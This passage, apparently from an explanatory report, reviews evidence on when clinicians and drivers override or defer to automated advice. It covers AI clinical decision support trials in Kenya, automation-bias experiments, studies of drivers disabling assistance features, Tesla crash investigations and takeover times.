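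Raters found a treatment error in 68% of visits whose treatment alert was left red, compared with 34% of those left green. The alert colour did not predict errors in choosing tests, which raters found in 29% of red visits and 31% of green ones. These figures include clinicians in the comparison group, who never saw the alerts, so they are better evidence about the software than about decisions to override it. The raters also often disagreed with one another, with kappa scores between 0.22 and 0.29. Those scores are far below the ones in the medication studies, where reviewers had narrower questions and fixed criteria.

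Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. Staff filed twelve safety reports across both groups, and Korom and colleagues concluded that AI Consult's advice had not caused harm in any of them. One report concerned an infant with low oxygen who died after several red alerts had recommended oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing. It's unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, because red alerts were not displaying reliably then.

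OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and writing, and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. The random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much their interests could have shaped the results, but an independent trial was still needed. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) says that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor", but a study that detected no effect on patients is weak support for that claim.

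There was already some reason to be cautious about the advice itself. In 2024 Penda's own staff had audited 100 outputs from an earlier version and found none unsafe. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September of that year. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the records. Clinicians followed more than half of these recommendations at least in part, though *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that follow-up found no patient worse off. If 7.8% was the true rate when Penda did its audit, the chance of finding no harmful output among 100 was less than one in a thousand. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, as the reviewers of drug-interaction alerts seem to have done.

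### The randomized trial

The independent trial began four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. This time nobody offered officers extra incentives to follow the alerts.

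The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the AI tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU reports the result as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, which obscures the slightly higher unadjusted rate with the tool.

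The trial may have understated the tool's effect. Officers shared clinics and could pass on what they had learned, and some in the comparison group may have used AI Consult during the earlier rollout. The researchers had also planned the trial on the optimistic assumption that the tool would halve treatment failures. According to Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. A separate panel of six Kenyan family physicians did judge the diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool.

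The same panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. That rejection rate is much lower than the 80% typical of drug-interaction alerts. The comparison is loose, though, because a red alert might contain several suggestions, and an officer who took one of them counted as partly following it.

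The panel found the officer's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. That figure includes officers who followed the advice as well as those who didn't, but it still limits how many of the overrides could have been right. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases and departed from some or all of it in 805. Even if all 195 decisions to follow the advice were among the 716 the panel found unjustified, the other 521 would have to be departures. The panel must therefore have found at least 521 of the 805 departures, or about 65%, unjustified.

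On that evidence, most of the officers who disregarded all or part of a red alert should have paid it more attention. Their patients rarely seem to have been harmed as a result within two weeks, perhaps because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better regardless of what is written in their notes.

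## What happens when drivers switch assistance off or overrule it

When a doctor overrides an alert, the override applies to one order, and the next order can trigger the alert again. A driver can also override a system once, by steering against its steering correction, but many cars let drivers turn the correction off for the whole trip or for as long as they own the car.

A driver who overrides the system is responding to something she can see, such as a cyclist or a lane marking the system has misread, so whether the override is a mistake depends on what was happening on the road at the time. If she switches lane keeping off in her driveway, she doesn't yet know whether she will need it, and she loses the useful corrections along with the useless ones. Whether that is a mistake depends on how many crashes the system prevents on average.

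### Counting cars and asking drivers

IIHS has checked the settings of cars that owners brought to dealerships for service. *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports that 51% of 983 cars had their lane systems on, while other crash avoidance features were on in 90% or more. *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that the share had risen to 87% of nearly 2,400 cars. In 11% of the cars, only the warning was on, so steering correction was active in about 76%. Front crash prevention, which covers collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, was on in 96%.

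Surveys suggest that switching assistance off is much more common. In a survey of 2,024 Australian drivers for the insurer IAG, 60% said they turn it off (Hines, *New IAG study*). Of British drivers surveyed, 54% had turned off at least one of five main features (Which?, *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend*). But a survey for another Australian insurer, AAMI (2025), found that only one in five turn assistance off.

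Collision Repair Mag's *Safety Switch* also gives 20%, which it attributes to a survey of more than 500 drivers by Monash University's accident research centre. That attribution is uncertain because the article doesn't name the report and carries a banner from AAMI's research, so it may conflate two studies. The reasons it lists differ from AAMI's, though, which suggests that there was a second survey.

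The two insurers' figures probably differ because they surveyed different groups. The same polling company ran both surveys within about two months. AAMI's sample represented Australian car drivers in general, according to River 1467, a local radio station, whereas Libatique, in *NRMA Insurance data shows rear-end crashes are Australia's most common collision*, notes that IAG's consisted of people whose cars had assistance features. If a third of AAMI's respondents had such cars and 60% of them had switched something off, that would be 20% of the whole sample. A third is plausible, since Hines cites a projection that about 40% of Australian vehicles will have these features by 2031.

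Drivers are also more likely to say they have switched something off when the question covers more features. Suppose, using invented figures, that every car has five features and each is off in 13% of cars, independently of the others. Then about half of all cars (1 − 0.87⁵) have at least one feature off. But a driver who dislikes one feature probably dislikes others, which would bring the share below half.

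Drivers who switch off one assistance feature may still use others. Hines reports that 57% of the drivers in IAG's survey use the systems regularly, and 60% turn assistance off. These figures add up to 117%, so at least 17% must do both. A driver who turns lane keeping off on a narrow road and back on afterwards could truthfully tell a pollster that she switches it off, but an inspector at a dealership would probably find it on.

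The dealership counts are therefore better evidence of how many cars are on the road with lane keeping off. They have limits too, since the 2024 study covered six carmakers around Washington, D.C., and owners who use a dealer for servicing may differ from those who don't. But survey figures can be hard to believe. In a British survey of 1,350 motorists, described in Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech*, 21.3% said they disable automatic emergency braking outright, five times the share of American cars that IIHS found with front crash prevention off. Some respondents may have been thinking of the warning chime.

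Professional drivers also switch systems off. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 56% of the more than 500 truck drivers surveyed turn lane keeping off. Truck drivers have far more training and practice than most car owners, so inexperience can't fully explain why people turn these systems off.

### Beeps, jerks and braking for nothing

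Among drivers in AAMI's survey who had disabled a feature, 69% called the features annoying, distracting or too sensitive. 23% thought they didn't need the help, and only 13% said they didn't trust it. Lane departure warnings were the feature they most often turned off or down.

Other drivers think the systems make driving more dangerous. Interia's *To najbardziej wkurza kierowców w nowych autach* reports that 34% of IAG's respondents said assistance could hinder safe driving, and 38% found it distracting. The article also gives two first-hand examples. One car warned the driver that he had lost concentration when he was looking right, along the curve of a slip road. Another braked to a stop because a van was approaching quickly on a side road.

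German drivers reported similar problems in a survey of 4,553 people by the market research firm Uscale, summarized in Dagens PS's *För mycket "pling och plong" i nya bilar*. More than eight in ten were satisfied with the technology overall. Just over a quarter switched off intelligent speed assistance, and 79% of those blamed the repeated warning sounds. Among drivers who were unhappy with emergency braking, 51% said it had braked for no obvious reason. Only those drivers were asked, so the figure doesn't apply to drivers in general.

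Some of these drivers may have missed a real hazard, but lane systems do act when nothing is wrong. Ian Reagan, who led the 2017 IIHS study, said the alerts can go off fairly often with no danger present, depending on how someone drives. Haghani and colleagues write that some people switch a system off after a single bad experience.

A driver who switches assistance off after one false alarm is judging it without counting the crashes it may have prevented. False alarms can happen every day, while even a very good system may prevent only one crash in many years of driving, and she might not recognize it if it did.

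### What a driver gives up

The largest recent study of what each feature prevents comes from PARTS, a partnership between NHTSA, the American road safety agency, and eleven carmakers that sell in the United States, including Toyota, Honda and Ford. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. For each feature, the researchers compared the type of crash it should prevent with other crashes that it shouldn't affect, which served as a measure of how much people drove. These are the estimated reductions:

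| Equipment | Type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Running into the vehicle ahead | 49% | 55% | 42% |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 9%* | 8% | 10% |
| Lane departure warning only | Single vehicle leaving the road | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
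| Warning and lane keeping | Single vehicle leaving the road | 5% | 9% | No clear effect |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Single vehicle leaving the road | 4% | 11% | 12% |

*Crashes with any reported injury.

If these figures apply to an individual driver, switching off emergency braking would roughly double her risk of running into the vehicle ahead. Lane keeping is the feature drivers most often switch off, and doing so would raise her risk of leaving the road by only about 6%, although such crashes can be severe. Emergency braking has improved, reducing rear-end crashes by 45.5% in cars from 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6% in those from 2021 to 2023.

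Lane warnings alone may do so little because many of the drivers who need them can't respond. IIHS cites an earlier finding that about a third of lane-drift crashes involve an incapacitated driver, such as one who has fallen asleep or become ill. A chime may wake a dozing driver but can't help one who is unconscious. Lane keeping can steer the car back, but an unconscious driver may soon drift out again.

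PARTS knew whether a car was built with a feature, but not whether the feature was on when the car crashed. This hardly matters for emergency braking, which nearly everyone leaves on, but it may hide part of the benefit of lane keeping. If only 51% of the cars had lane keeping on, and it did nothing in the others, a 5% reduction in crashes across all of them would mean roughly 10% where it was on, and the 9% reduction in injury crashes would become about 18%. That would still be far below the effect of emergency braking. The calculation also assumes that drivers who leave lane keeping on are no more careful than those who turn it off, which may be false.

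Other estimates of the benefits of lane systems are higher. Monash researchers linked them to 22% fewer fatal or serious injury crashes, according to CarExpert's *Australian study says lane keeping aids can save lives*. Hines reports that in an analysis of 100,000 Australian collisions for IAG, lane keeping reduced sideswipes by "up to" 40%, which leaves the typical effect unclear. PARTS excluded sideswipes because police reports didn't show which car had left its lane, so its estimates may miss some of the crashes lane keeping prevents. For pedestrian braking, a presentation by Wakeman (2025) gives a 27% crash reduction, three times the PARTS figure.

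IIHS says it sees no such crash benefit from lane centring combined with adaptive cruise control, and the PARTS results are mostly consistent with that. Cars with lane centring had almost the same reduction in crashes as cars with only the warning and lane keeping. The 12% reduction in fatal and serious crashes may indicate some added benefit, but the plausible range is about 1% to 21%. In *Freihändiges Fahren mit Fahrerassistenzsystemen (SAE Level 2)* (2025), ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, also sees limited benefit in hands-free systems and warns that drivers may lose track of which tasks the car is handling.

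Drivers who never turn on lane centring lose some comfort but, as far as anyone has shown, little or no safety. In the Carscoops survey, about a quarter of British owners whose cars have adaptive cruise control never use it, and there is no good reason to count that as a safety problem. Surveys that ask about "assistance" in general group these drivers with people who disable emergency braking.

Hines's headline claims that 7,850 casualties a year would be "preventable if drivers kept ADAS on" (advanced driver assistance systems). The analysis behind this figure, which IAG commissioned, assumes that every car in Australia has these features and that drivers use them consistently. Most Australian cars don't have them yet, so much of the gain would come from replacing old cars rather than persuading drivers to leave the features on.

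### Full throttle in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, at about 8 p.m., a Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street in Katy, near Houston. The speed limit was 30 mph, and the street ended at a junction where drivers had to turn right. The car went straight on at more than 70 mph and crashed into a house. The crash killed a woman inside the house and left the driver with minor injuries.

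The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, released its first account on 15 July. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's most advanced Level 2 system. Data from the car indicated that he then overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

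The NTSB's account describes what the driver did with the accelerator but does not cover who or what was steering. News reports went further. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* said that the finding cleared Tesla's software, and the headline of Condon's (2026) *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* said that a human was steering.

It also does not establish which functions stayed active after the driver pressed the accelerator. According to the manual for Autosteer, Tesla's simpler steering system, the car will not brake for obstacles while the driver is pressing the accelerator. If Full Self-Driving works the same way, the software may still have been steering when the car reached the end of the street, but it would not have braked. The final report may show which functions were active, since the investigators have the car's data.

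The driver told police that he had passed out. If so, he may have pressed the pedal unintentionally, and "override" describes only how the car treated the signal. A fully pressed accelerator reads 100% whether the driver is impatient, unconscious or trying to brake with the wrong pedal. The Next Web reports that investigators found searches on his phone for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough" and "Tesla FSD too timid", which suggest that he wanted the car to go faster but don't show whether he was conscious that evening.

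The crash shows how little protection an assistance system may offer once the driver overrides it. It doesn't show that people should have less power over assisted cars than over ordinary ones, because an ordinary car would also have accelerated. Hardly anyone has a good reason to hold the accelerator to the floor on a 30 mph street that is about to end, so the case for blocking this is nearly as strong as the case for blocking the 38-tablet dose. A carmaker could program the car to cut power when it is going far above the speed limit and the map shows the road ending. But maps contain mistakes, and a driver might be accelerating to avoid something.

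### When drivers brake before the car does

Taking over can also get a driver out of danger. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) assembled 16,446 clips of real takeovers by 364 drivers. About two-thirds involved carmakers' systems, and the rest involved openpilot, assistance software that owners install themselves. Each clip has 20 seconds of road video and data on the car's speed, the driver's use of the controls and the state of the system.

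Many of these takeovers had nothing to do with errors, because drivers often took control to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light that the system couldn't handle. Wang and Zhou excluded these clips and the unclear ones, which left 6,206. The number of takeovers is therefore an even less reliable measure of a car's mistakes than the override rate is of bad alerts.

In a separate review of 749 safety-critical cases, the most common situation was a car closing rapidly on the vehicle ahead (43%). Another 11% involved a vehicle suddenly cutting in. In 97 of the 323 rapid-closing cases, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or didn't match them. The assistance system may have failed to detect it in time, but the recordings can't show which component was at fault or whether the carmaker's own software had detected the vehicle.

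In one clip, the car barely slowed for most of its approach to the vehicle ahead, and then the driver braked sharply. Wang and Zhou ran two standard models of how people follow other cars on the same measurements, and both began braking earlier than the assistance system had.

They measured danger by time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 20-metre gap closing at 8 metres per second gives a time to collision of 2.5 seconds. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing in when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before.

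A fall in time to collision after a driver takes over doesn't necessarily mean that taking over made things worse, because the gap keeps shrinking until she has slowed to the speed of the vehicle ahead. Let *s* be the gap and *c* the closing speed. To avoid a collision, the driver must slow, relative to the vehicle ahead, at a rate of at least *c*²/(2*s*), which is 1.6 m/s² in the example. Time to collision starts to rise only when she slows at more than *c*²/*s*, or 3.2 m/s². A driver who brakes steadily at 2 m/s² would therefore avoid the crash, even though the time to collision would fall at first. Wang and Zhou estimate that in about three-quarters of these cases, the car stopped closing in or the time to collision recovered within five seconds.

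The drivers also seem to have responded to real differences in how the car behaved. Wang and Zhou used how people braked after taking over to predict how a person would have driven in the seconds before. The faster the assisted car was closing the gap compared with that prediction, the more likely the driver was to take over. The effect was modest, and accounting for it only slightly improved predictions of takeovers.

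Nobody knows how many of these interventions prevented a crash, because the car might have braked late, or emergency braking might have activated, if the driver had waited. But in 40% of the rapid-closing cases the time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover, and many drivers braked hard, so at least one of them probably avoided a crash. The clips include only takeovers, not the occasions when a driver should have taken over and didn't, so they can't provide a figure like the share of appropriate overrides in medicine.

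Most of the useful takeovers in these safety-critical cases involved slowing down, whereas the driver in Katy sped up. That supports treating the brake and accelerator differently. Braking can be a mistake, especially with a lorry close behind, but it reduces the force of most crashes, and late or blocked braking may be fatal. A carmaker could therefore leave the brake override unlimited and put some limit on the accelerator override.

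### Systems that people leave on

Part of the increase in the use of lane systems since 2017 probably came from better design. In the 2017 study, drivers could turn most of the systems off with a button, but owners of the Volvo XC90 had to go through several steps in a menu, and 86% of those cars had the system on. By 2024, slightly more than half of the cars required drivers to use a menu to turn the system off. Most carmakers in the newer study also used vibrations in the seat or steering wheel to alert drivers, or offered them as an option. The two that used only lights and sounds had a substantially lower share of cars with the system on.

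Vibrations make the system less annoying, whereas putting the setting in a menu makes it harder to turn off, so a high rate of use can include many dissatisfied drivers. Searching for the setting while driving can also be dangerous.

Another approach is to turn the system back on every time the car starts, so that drivers can switch it off for only one trip at a time. In 2017 all the lane systems that IIHS examined kept the setting from the previous trip, so a driver who pressed the button once might not have lane keeping again for years. EU rules now require emergency braking and emergency lane keeping to come back on at each start. Many drivers dislike having their choice reversed. In AutoScout24's *Assistenzsysteme bei Fahrzeugen geliebt oder gehasst?* (2026), a survey of 500 Austrian drivers, two-thirds wanted to decide for themselves whether the systems stay on.

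Some carmakers reduce the need to switch assistance off by letting the driver and the car steer together. In the IIHS survey, owners of such cars were less likely than other respondents to say they would keep their hands off the wheel beside a truck near the lane line. The two groups gave similar answers for a clear, empty road, so the owners of these cars don't seem to be people who always hold the wheel.

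Each group included one make that allowed hands-free driving (Ford in one, General Motors in the other) and one that required hands on the wheel (Nissan and Tesla, respectively), so hands-free driving alone doesn't explain the result. Tests in which the same people drive both kinds of car would still be more convincing than a survey.

Rating organizations now plan to penalize carmakers whose systems intrude too much. Interia reports that ANCAP, which rates new cars in Australia and New Zealand, announced that from 2026 it would deduct points for systems that are oversensitive or intervene too aggressively. Its tests in real traffic include checks of how accurately cars read signs and how they correct the steering. McNamara (2026), in *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped*, reports that Matthew Avery, strategy chief of ANCAP's European counterpart, Euro NCAP, promised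 to improve the technology. According to Dagens PS, Euro NCAP is collecting data on false warnings and unwanted interventions on public roads during 2026 and aims to include them in its ratings from 2029.

Carmakers could also make their systems less sensitive. The systems would miss more dangers, but that may be worth accepting if fewer false alarms persuade more drivers to keep them on. In an invented example, one lane system corrects 90 of every 100 dangerous drifts when it is on but also makes 500 needless corrections, and drivers keep it on 51% of the time. A less sensitive system corrects 70 and makes 100 needless corrections, and drivers keep it on 87% of the time. Allowing for the time each system is off, the first corrects about 46 of every 100 dangerous drifts and the second about 61. If drivers couldn't switch either system off, the first would correct 20 more than the second,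 but drivers would have to put up with 400 more needless corrections.

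## Whether people notice in time that the automation is wrong

Override records don't show when someone should have overruled the system but did nothing. To learn how often that happens, researchers plant errors in a system's advice and count how many people catch them, or film drivers to see whether they are watching the road.

### Four ways to miss an error

To override a faulty system successfully, a person has to be paying attention, notice that something is wrong, correctly decide what to do instead, and act before the harm is done.

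To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a driver has an 80% chance of getting through each of the four steps, provided she got through the one before. Her chance of a successful override is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If a camera made sure she was always paying attention, her chance would rise only to 0.8³, or about 51%, because she could still fail at the other three steps.

Doctors can click through alerts without reading them. But a doctor who asks an AI tool about a diagnosis is already looking at its answer and usually has minutes to think, so she mostly has to detect the error and judge whether she or the tool is right. A driver would often recognize an obvious error at once, such as the car heading for a barrier, but she has to be looking and have enough time left to react.

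### Sixty patients with false labels

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians could learn from experience that an AI system was wrong. In two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 imaginary patients who had a made-up disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

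The "high" and "low" labels were false, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, whatever their label. The correct effectiveness score was therefore 50 out of 100 for both groups, the difference between the two recovery rates. The 105 physicians gave the drug to 89% of "high" patients and 56% of "low" ones, so many "low" patients went without a drug that would have helped them. Afterwards, the physicians scored its effectiveness at 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group.

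This mistake is partly excusable. The average physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other, and in samples that small, recovery rates could easily differ by 14 percentage points by chance. A physician who started by believing the labels may never have seen clear evidence against them.

The physicians' errors in the second experiment are harder to excuse. In it, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so its correct score was zero. The average physician left 19 of the 30 "low" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered anyway. Yet the 118 physicians scored the drug at 47 for "low" patients and 68 for "high" patients, missing both that the labels were false and that the drug did nothing.

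Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the label may have been sensible, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no patient histories. All the participants saw labels attributed to AI, so the experiments can't show whether false labels from a senior colleague would have misled them just as much. Physicians who rated the system as more reliable were no more influenced by it than the others, which suggests that asking doctors how much they trust a tool is a poor way to predict who will follow its mistakes.

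### When the advice is wrong

Other experiments give doctors more realistic cases. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

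Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. On conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without seeing its predictions and 50% of the time with them.

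Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice given to half of them. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and those with the flawed version scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

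Counting every wrong answer that matches the AI's can overstate automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read the same cases with and without AI. The AI displayed a wrong prediction in about 120 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of them, or 77.5%. But in 81 of those 93, the pathologist was also wrong without the AI, probably because the cases were hard for both people and software. In the other 12, the pathologist was right without the AI and wrong with it.

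Those 12 look more serious as a share of the readings that were right without the AI. There were at most 39 of these among the 120, so at least 31% turned into errors. Across the whole trial, however, 477 readings went from wrong to right and 32 got worse.

### Telling good advice from bad

A doctor who rejected everything an AI suggested would never be misled by it, but she would get no benefit from it either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both how often physicians accepted wrong suggestions and how often they rejected correct ones. Forty-six physicians who treat skin disease answered 16 questions each, 736 in all. They answered alone first, then saw a language model's answer with passages cited from guidelines and textbooks, and could change their own answer.

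The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 171 cases the physician was wrong at first and the model was right, and the physician switched to the model's answer in 110 of them (64%). In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and the physician kept the correct answer in 31 of them (65%). The physicians therefore didn't follow the model blindly, but they gave up about a third of their correct answers when the model contradicted them.

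By these counts, the physicians did worse than if they had always taken the model's answer, which was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%). If they had always known whether to believe the model or themselves, they would have been right in 692 (94%).

The cited passages improved some answers and worsened others. Physicians adopted correct advice more than twice as often when they thought a citation supported it. But when they thought a citation supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct one in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. A passage can be about the right disease without proving the answer. The numbers are small, and physicians already leaning towards the model's answer may have been more likely to see support in the text, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference.

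### Doctor and AI compared with either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from several fields, published between 2020 and 2023. People working with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average they did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. These losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Adding AI tended to help when the person was the stronger of the two, but when the AI was stronger, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

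Early medical studies fit that account. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that physicians with access to GPT-4 scored about the same as those using conventional resources, while the model alone scored far higher than either group. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues also found that showing radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading when the two overlapped. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually assign each case either to a person or to the AI.

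Newer trials more often find that AI improves doctors' work. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 70 clinicians used a customized version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnosis with theirs. The paper reports accuracy of 82% to 85% with the AI and 75% with conventional resources. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, software offered suggestions while the physician was talking to the patient. The correct diagnosis was among the physician's top three in 75% of consultations with the software and 65% without it.

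The AI was weaker than the physicians in one study of sepsis treatment. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases and asked how much fluid and blood pressure medication each patient should get. A panel of five experts had already rated every option. The model did well across thousands of past patients but poorly on complicated cases like those in the study.

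| Study | Measure | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Correct answers on skin disease | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | Optimal sepsis treatment | 47.1% | 56.3% | 31.8% |

Physicians who saw the sepsis model's single recommendation did much better than the model, and may have done better than physicians alone, though that difference could be due to chance. They chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they hadn't seen it, and the increase was similar whether the plan was good or poor. But when it was poor, many chose a neighbouring plan, such as one with a little more fluid, and those plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

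A few of the physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. One felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". If thinking harder is a typical response, advice can be useful even when it is wrong, because it makes a doctor look again. The physicians in Vinas's experiments couldn't look again, since they had no other information about the patient.

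The main change since the meta-analysis is that AI now more often improves doctors' performance. Doctors who use it still seem to fall short of the AI alone where it is stronger, and they may beat it where they know more than it does. This comparison is rough because Chanda's physicians answered every question twice, and the second attempt might have raised their scores even without AI. Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's work, such as deciding what to ask the patient.

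### A month with lane centring

The physicians in the sepsis experiment spent a median of 106 seconds on each case, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel 2.1 miles.

Drivers also become less attentive as they get used to the automation. In a study published in 2020 by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a small group of volunteers spent a month driving a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control. After a month, they were more than twice as likely as at the beginning to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Once they were used to the lane centring, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

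The ratio of 12 may be less alarming than it sounds. People rarely take both hands off the wheel of a car that isn't steering itself, so even occasional lapses with Pilot Assist would produce a large ratio. Drivers with both hands off the wheel may also still be watching the road. The change over the month is more worrying, because it suggests that drivers will look more attentive in a short test of a new system than they will be once they are used to it.

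### Five seconds at 70 mph

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The average was about three seconds in the earlier experiments the paper reviewed, many of which staged something urgent.

At 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres a second, so it travels about 156 metres during a five-second takeover. Suppose a stationary lorry is 156 metres ahead when the driver gets the request to take over. Once she has control, she needs about 70 more metres to stop, even if she brakes hard, at 7 m/s².

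| Takeover time | Distance left when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 78 m | Stops about 8 m short |
| 3 seconds | 62 m | Hits the lorry at about 23 mph |
| 5 seconds | None | Hits the lorry at 70 mph |

Half a second can be the difference between a safe stop and a collision. Carmakers have to design for the slowest drivers as well, so the average time drivers need to take back control is of limited use to them.

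These times also start from a request to take over. An assisted car that has failed to detect the lorry won't make one, so the driver has to notice the danger herself, and her response time starts only when she next looks up. The UN rules allow five seconds before the car must tell her to look back at the road, and it travels another 156 metres in that time.

### Six seconds without a hand on the wheel

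In March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane at a motorway fork in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver died. Unlike the driver in Katy, who had pressed the accelerator, he did nothing with the controls.

The car recorded no braking or evasive steering before the crash and detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds. The sensor measured force on the wheel, so it could have missed a hand resting lightly there. Phone records indicated that a game was active on the driver's phone during the journey. The NTSB inferred from the car and phone records that he was probably distracted by the game and relying too much on Autopilot, though no camera recorded where he was looking.

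His family also told investigators that he had complained of the car veering towards the same barrier on earlier trips. This evidence is less certain because it relies on their memory of what he said. If they remembered correctly, he had already noticed the fault and knew what to do about it, but he wasn't paying attention on the morning it killed him.

### Cameras pointed at the driver

A driver monitoring system is designed to detect inattention before it becomes dangerous. Older versions infer it from steering, and newer ones use a camera to track the driver's eyes and head. In the United States, drivers can usually turn on the camera versions only while partial automation is running, although people also get distracted when they steer for themselves.

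Subaru's DriverFocus also works in ordinary driving. *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) reports an IIHS survey of 3,475 owners. Among those who used it, 97% had received a distraction alert in the previous 30 days, and only 12% said they were never actually distracted when one sounded. Most thought the system helped them avoid distractions, and 19% believed an alert had helped them avoid a crash.

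Some of the alerts that owners considered false were probably correct. 37% said that at the time they had been adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls, which means looking away from the road. Others were changing lanes, when drivers should glance sideways. Only 9% thought the system had failed to alert them when it could have, but a distracted driver would have difficulty noticing a missing alert.

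Only 1.7% of the owners Subaru invited completed the survey, and most respondents were men and over 60. The results show that many drivers will tolerate a camera, but not how many crashes it prevents.

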